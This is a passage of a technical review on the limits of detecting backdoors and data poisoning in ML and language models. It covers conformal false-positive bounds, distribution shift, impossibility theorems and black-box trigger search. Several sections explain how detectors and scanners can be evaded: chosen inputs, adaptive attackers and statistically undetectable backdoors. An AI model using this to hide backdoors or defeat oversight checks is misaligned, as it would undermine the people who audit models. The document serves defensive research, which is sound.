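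This weakens the guarantee in two ways. The first stage picks the reference pairs for their extreme mismatch, so they are not a random sample of the poison. Poisoned pairs with a smaller mismatch may have somewhat different captions, and some reference pairs may be clean pairs with bad captions. The bound also doesn't cover any poisoned pair that the first stage sets aside as clean. An attacker's captions may still be similar enough for the method to work well, but the way CASCADE chooses the pairs doesn't ensure exchangeability.

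CASCADE also scores the candidate against all *q* reference captions, but each reference caption against only the other *q* − 1. With *q* = 2, a poisoned candidate can get the smallest p-value, 1/3, in up to two thirds of draws, even if all three captions are exchangeable. This difference matters less when *q* is large, because one caption then hardly changes an average.

Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE against several attacks on CC3M, a large collection of images and captions. They report that it wrongly flagged 5.79% of clean pairs on average when its threshold was loose enough to catch every poisoned pair. This figure describes how well the scores separate clean pairs from poisoned ones, but a defender couldn't choose that threshold without knowing which pairs were poisoned. It is also only a measurement, because the theorem doesn't bound the false-positive rate.

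The attacks poisoned 0.5% of the pairs. At that rate, a million pairs would include 5,000 poisoned ones, and CASCADE would flag all of them along with about 57,600 clean ones. About 92% of the flagged pairs would be clean, but a defender who discarded every flagged pair would still keep 94% of the clean data.

A defender with both clean and poisoned reference data could run both tests and bound both errors. But if clean and poisoned scores overlap, some samples will look compatible with both groups, and the defender has to decide how to handle them without a guarantee.

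## What does a bound on false detections leave uncovered?

Most of the bounds so far limit how often a detector flags clean inputs or clean models from an assumed source. They can fail when the inputs come from a different source, and they do not limit how often the detector misses a backdoor.

### When the inputs change

Suppose a detector neuron has a proved false-detection rate of at most 0.2% on prompts from last year's distribution. This year, 99% of prompts follow that distribution, and the other 1% resemble the trigger so closely that they all activate the neuron. The false-detection rate can reach 0.99 × 0.2% + 1% = 1.198%, about six times the bound. The theorem is still correct because it covers only last year's distribution.

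The total variation distance gives a general limit on such increases. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. The inputs that fire a detector form one such set, so

actual rate ≤ bound + distance.

In the example, the distance is at most 1%, because only 1% of the prompts have changed, and the formula gives 1.2%.

The distance is added to the bound, so a small shift weakens the strongest guarantees the most. A distance of 1% raises a 10% bound to 11%, but it raises a one-in-a-million bound to just over 1%.

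The corrected bound can also be very loose. In the tests of stealth edits, the factual statements were short, while the Wikipedia texts had random lengths between 2 and 100 tokens. If all the statements had fewer than 20 tokens, about four fifths of the Wikipedia texts would be longer than any of them, and the distance between the two distributions would be at least 0.8. Adding that to Mamba's Wikipedia bound of 0.05% would give a limit of more than 80% for factual statements, but the measured rate of false detections on them was only 0.06%.

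Users rarely know the distance between the two distributions. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls it impractical to estimate without their probability densities. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a limit that uses the change in the scores, which can be much smaller than the change in the raw data. If a bank's customers start asking about mortgages instead of credit cards, their prompts change a great deal, but the detector's scores may hardly change.

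Measuring the change in clean scores requires clean inputs from the new source. A user who has them can count the alarms or recalculate the bound. In the example above, the 1% of prompts that resemble the trigger are all close to one another, so at least 0.01% of all pairs are close. The recalculated bound would therefore be at least 1%.

### Inputs that someone has chosen

A bound over random inputs gives no information about an input that someone has chosen. If a million different prompts are equally common and a neuron fires on 0.2% of them, 2,000 prompts cause false detections. Someone who finds one of these prompts can send it repeatedly, and the neuron will fire every time. In the formula above, a source that always sends the same prompt has a distance of nearly 1 from ordinary traffic, so the corrected bound is vacuous.

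Measurements on random text have the same limitation. Even the varied documents of Pile-10k were not a selection of texts that resemble the triggers.

Sutton and colleagues' theorem for a random trigger gives some protection against malicious prompts, because it holds for every fixed prompt. The person choosing the prompt must know nothing about the trigger except the distribution it came from. With a bound of 0.2% per prompt, 100 attempts have at most a 20% chance of firing the neuron. This is true even if the person bases each attempt on earlier results, as long as those results reveal only whether the neuron fired. Until it fires, every result is the same, so the person could have written the list of prompts in advance. The protection disappears if the person can read the trigger's direction from the model's weights.

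Pham and Sun trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits, then searched for a 3 × 3 pixel patch that would change its answers. One patch made the network answer "2" on at least 80% of the test images that it would otherwise have classified correctly as another digit, and another patch did the same for "5". Ordinary digits would rarely contain either patch, so a test on random images would probably not have revealed the problem. The experiment tested a classifier rather than a detector, but a detector with a low alarm rate on random inputs could still have a similar weakness.

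### Restoring a guarantee after a shift

Conformal calibration can allow for some changes in the inputs. One approach gives more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new ones. An input's weight is the number of times more common that kind of input is in the new data than in the old. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, describe the resulting p-value for a new input with score *s* and weight *w*:

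(*w* + the total weight of calibration inputs that score at least *s*) / (*w* + the total weight of all calibration inputs).

With the right weights, a detector that fires when this p-value is at most 1% has a false-positive rate of at most 1% on the new data. As with ordinary conformal calibration, this bound holds on average over calibration sets.

Weighting the inputs makes the detector weaker. Suppose 999 calibration inputs have a total weight of 999, and a new input has a weight of 20. Even if the new input scores higher than every calibration input, its p-value is 20/1,019, or 1.96%, so it can't raise an alarm at the 1% level. Nor can any other input with a weight above about 10.

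A randomised version multiplies the new input's weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. For the input in this example, the p-value falls between 0 and 1.96%, and the detector flags it about half the time. Sending the same input again might give a different verdict.

Hennhöfer and Preisach suggest smoothing the weighted calibration scores into a continuous curve, which avoids both problems. In their experiments, this restored detections where the first method made none. However, the smoothed version's guarantee holds only as the number of calibration inputs approaches infinity, so its error rate with a few hundred has to be measured.

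Reweighting also requires the old data to contain the kinds of input that became more common. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the method does not cover shifts between distributions that don't overlap. If last year's prompts included nothing like the trigger, no reweighting of them can represent the 1% of current prompts that resemble it.

Hennhöfer and Preisach estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If many of the new inputs contain the trigger, the classifier may give them high weights, as it would for any kind of input that had become more common. Inputs with high weights are the hardest to flag, so the detector could miss the backdoor. The method clips extreme weights, which would limit this effect but not necessarily remove it.

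The effective sample size measures how much calibration data is lost to reweighting. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. In an example in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), 2,000 calibration points have an effective size of 875. The actual loss also depends on which points get the weight. With a threshold that a fifth of scores exceed, giving more weight to high scores made the variance of the error rate across calibration sets 12% larger than the effective size would imply. A shift towards high scores also causes more false alarms.

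A second approach needs no weights, but the user has to set a limit on the shift in advance. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow every score to move by up to ε and a share ρ of the inputs to then change in any way. *When Environments Shift* (2026) restates their threshold for a target false-positive rate α as the 1 − α + ρ quantile of the calibration scores, plus ε.

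If α = 2%, ρ = 1% and ε = 0, the threshold moves from the 98th to the 99th percentile of clean scores. For normally distributed scores, it moves from 2.05 to 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If α is only 1.1%, it moves from 2.29 to 3.09 standard deviations, and the detector misses more triggers. If α is 0.2%, the quantile level would have to be 1.008, which is impossible, so no finite threshold can guarantee that rate when 1% of the inputs could be anything.

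The same rule covers chosen inputs if they make up at most a share ρ of the traffic. Even if all of them cause false detections, the overall rate stays below the target.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested such methods on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. The methods produce a set of possible labels for each image, and the set should contain the true label at a chosen rate. After calibration on clean photographs, ordinary conformal prediction missed its target for every corruption. The most robust method met its target at the two mildest levels of corruption. All the methods got worse as the corruption increased, and allowing for larger shifts required larger sets of labels. Similarly, a detector that allows for larger shifts needs a higher threshold and misses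 more triggers.

### Missed backdoors as a testing problem

A detector that never fires has no false detections, so a bound on false detections can't ensure that a detector catches anything. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a detector can have low rates of both false detections and missed backdoors against any backdoor.

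In this model, a fair coin decides whether an attacker poisons the training data. If the data is poisoned, each training sample has a probability γ of coming from a poisoned distribution instead of the clean one. The detector must decide whether poisoning occurred. Its risk is the probability of a wrong answer, which is the average of its false-positive rate and its miss rate. A detector that never reports poisoning has a risk of 50%, the same as random guessing.

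They compare four types of detector:

| Type | What the detector receives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some clean samples |
| 1 | The training data and some clean samples |
| 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution |
| 3 | The training data and both exact distributions, clean and poisoned |

The task gets easier down the table, because someone with the training data can train the model, and someone with the clean distribution can generate clean samples. Anything impossible for type 2 is therefore also impossible for types 0 and 1.

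Type 3 is a classical statistical problem, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best possible detector. With *N* training samples, its risk is at least

1/2 − (γ*N*/2) × the total variation distance between clean and poisoned samples.

For example, suppose 1% of 1,000 training samples are poisoned on average. A detector can then achieve a risk of 10% only if the distance between clean and poisoned samples is at least 8%. Below that, the two are too similar even for a detector that knows exactly what both look like.

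Pichler and colleagues then assume that the poisoned samples are very different from clean ones, with a distance of at least 1 − β for some small β. That would make detection easy for a type 3 detector if enough of the data were poisoned. But a type 2 detector has to work without knowing the poisoned distribution, and the theorem requires a low risk for every possible pair of distributions. If there are infinitely many possible samples, no type 2 detector can guarantee a risk below 50%, however large the training set.

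When the number of possible samples is finite, the theorem gives a minimum training set size that grows roughly with the square root of that number, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. Suppose there are a million possible samples, all equally likely in clean data, while poisoned data come only from some unknown set of 1,000. The distance between the two distributions is 0.999, but a detector that doesn't know the set can notice the poisoning only when samples repeat unusually often. Among 20 poisoned samples, the chance of any repeat is only 17%.

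With β = 0.001 and a risk of 10%, the minimum is about 40 training samples in this example. For CIFAR-10, which has about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images, the minimum is more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ samples. Pichler and colleagues conclude that universal detection is infeasible for all but the smallest tables of data. Collecting more clean samples for comparison wouldn't help, because even perfect knowledge of the clean distribution isn't enough.

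They also prove that detection is possible when the training set is large enough compared with the number of possible samples, but this sufficient size is far larger than the minimum. For a table with 100 possible rows, 10% poisoned data and the same β and risk, the theorem requires about 3.8 million training samples. The two theorems don't settle whether detection is possible for Iris, a well-known table of 150 flowers. The minimum for Iris is about 60 samples, but guaranteed detection would require more than 40 trillion, even if all the data were poisoned.

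The analysis also connects backdoor detection with out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising data that come from a different source than a set of known examples. This task is learnable for a class of distribution pairs if an algorithm given enough known examples can get as close as desired to the best possible error rate for every pair in the class. Pichler and colleagues prove that it is learnable on whole training sets exactly when a type 1 detector can match any type 3 detector as closely as desired. In such a class, the defender loses almost nothing by not knowing the backdoor in advance. The impossibility theorem shows that the class of all very different pairs is too broad for this, so defenders have to narrow it with assumptions about the data or the attack.

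A similar result holds for input detectors. Suppose 1% of cases are triggered inputs to backdoored models, and at least 1% are clean inputs to clean models. If there are infinitely many possible samples, every detector has an error rate of at least 1% for some pair of distributions, and a detector that never flags anything already has an error rate of 1%.

Similarly, when a scanner checks finished models, its true-positive rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of backdoored and clean models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for some networks this distance can be so small that no scanner can reliably tell backdoored models from clean ones, even with access to all the weights.

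### How many random tests find a rare trigger?

Someone without access to the weights can still send inputs to the model and watch for bad behaviour. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that behave exactly like safe ones unless the input contains a trigger. Triggers may be rare in tests but common in use, as in one of the paper's examples, where a self-driving car has hardly ever encountered snow in testing but its owner lives where it snows all the time.

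If each independent test has a probability *h* of containing the trigger, the rule of three gives about 3/*h* tests for a 95% chance of at least one hit. When *h* is one in a million, that is about 3 million tests, or 35 days at one test per second. The chance of a hit is only 1% after 10,000 tests and 63% after a million.

The tester also has to notice the hit. If only one hit in ten produces output that looks wrong, the count rises to 30 million.

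Srivastava's lower bound describes what the tester can conclude from clean results. Let δ be the share of inputs in use that contain the trigger, and let *L* be the extra harm per triggered input, on a scale from 0 to 1. After *m* tests, any estimate of the average harm in use has an expected error of at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − *h*)^*m*

for either the safe model or the unsafe one. The factor (1 − *h*)^*m* is the chance that every test misses the trigger. Suppose δ = 10%, *L* = 1 and the safe model does no harm. The average harm is then either 0 or 10%. With *h* at one in a million and 10,000 tests, the formula gives an error of at least 2.5 percentage points.

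This lower bound is loose by a factor of two. When no test hits the trigger, both models produce the same results, so the tester must give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 5% is off by 5 points for each model, and any other estimate is further off for one of them.

Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't necessarily help. If the triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs, any *m* tests have at most an *mh* chance of finding one, however the tester chooses them. But users also rarely encounter such triggers, so the resulting lower bound on the error is tiny, about a quarter of *h*. Srivastava relies on cryptographic assumptions to argue that no efficient tester could find triggers that are rare in tests and common in use.

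The paper also considers a probe that reads the model's internal state, as a detector neuron does. The number of samples needed then depends on the probe's error rates instead of the trigger's rarity. However, the printed formula for correcting the probe's errors doesn't work in general. Suppose a trigger appears in 1% of inputs and always causes full harm, and the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggered and clean inputs. The formula's estimate of average harm then converges to −0.8% instead of the correct 1%. The lower bounds for testing without access to the weights do not depend on this part of the paper.

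### Proving that a trigger does not exist

Pham and Sun's verification method avoids searching for rare triggers because it examines all triggers of a given shape at once. In their experiments, the shape was a 3 × 3 pixel patch on a 28 × 28 pixel greyscale image. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 4.7 × 10²¹ such patches, and each can go in 676 positions.

The method treats the nine pixels of the patch as unknowns and calculates limits on the network's outputs. If the highest possible score for the target digit is below the lowest possible score for some other digit, no patch in that position can work on that image. For each batch of images, the method tries to rule out every position, either this way or by showing that no single patch could satisfy the conditions for all the images at once. Only the images are a random sample, so the trigger's rarity doesn't matter.

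The conclusion has the form "no patch of this size makes the network choose this digit on at least 90% of images", subject to the test's chosen error probabilities. It holds whether the patch's effect would come from poisoned data, a direct change to the weights or an accident of training.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the two concern different questions. Pichler and colleagues ask whether somebody poisoned the training data, which may not be detectable from the finished network. Pham and Sun ask whether a certain kind of working trigger exists, which depends only on the network and the images. Their method would be right to reject a network with such a trigger even if it had been trained on clean data. CBD's detection certificate also requires restrictions on the trigger's size and resistance to noise.

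The restriction has to be fairly narrow. A proof for 3 × 3 patches doesn't cover 4 × 4 patches, triggers that vary from image to image, or patches that work on only 70% of images. Lower success rates are also harder to rule out. With five images per batch, the method needs proofs for clearly more than 41% of batches to rule out a success rate of 90%, and clearly more than 67% to rule out 80%.

Pham and Sun tried to rule out success rates of 80% and 90% for six small networks. Their best results were at 90% with five images per batch, where they verified three networks for all ten digits and a fourth for nine. At 80%, some verifications of these four networks ran out of time. The fastest network took about half an hour at 90% with five images per batch, while the slowest, with five layers of 50 neurons, reached the ten-hour limit at every setting.

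Another, easier test on 51 networks checked whether any patch works on all of 100 fixed images. The method ruled out such a patch in 455 of 510 combinations of network and digit, including all those for the largest networks, one of which had 1,024 neurons per layer. Even in those cases, a patch could still work on 99 of the images. In the worst case, the number of operations in the output calculation grows with the cube of the layer width, so doubling the width can multiply it by eight. Language models are far wider than these networks, and their triggers can be phrases of any length.

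### Impossibility results are worst cases too

The impossibility theorem shows that every detector fails on some pair of clean and poisoned distributions, but it doesn't show how many backdoors a detector can catch. One detector may fail on pairs that another handles easily, and the pairs on which a detector fails may never occur in practice. In the example with a million equally likely samples, the clean data have no structure. Real photographs have regularities that a detector can use but can't assume in the theorem's setting.

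Pichler and colleagues say that detection can work in specific scenarios, and they cite successful methods as evidence. Srivastava states that the bounds come from worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have such hidden behaviour. The count of 3 million tests applies only if the tests are random and the trigger is as rare as assumed.

Backdoors in language models are often easier to find than their exact triggers, because part of a trigger can be enough to set one off. Suppose a trigger consists of three particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A random string of three tokens would match it once in 125 trillion tests on average, so a 95% chance of a match would take about 370 trillion tests. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in their smallest models, a single token from the trigger often worked about half the time. If one such token exists, a random single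 token sets off the backdoor once in 100,000 tests on average, and about 300,000 tests give the same 95% chance.

Their scanner searches more cleverly than that and caught 36 of 41 backdoored models, so not every backdoor is as well hidden as the worst case. However, the researchers trained those models themselves, and nobody designed the backdoors to defeat this scanner. Pichler and colleagues argue that evaluations should let the attacker respond to the detector, because an attacker can adapt to a detector once it is published. A detection rate measured on existing backdoors is therefore better evidence about accidental backdoors and careless attackers than about an attacker who has studied the detector.
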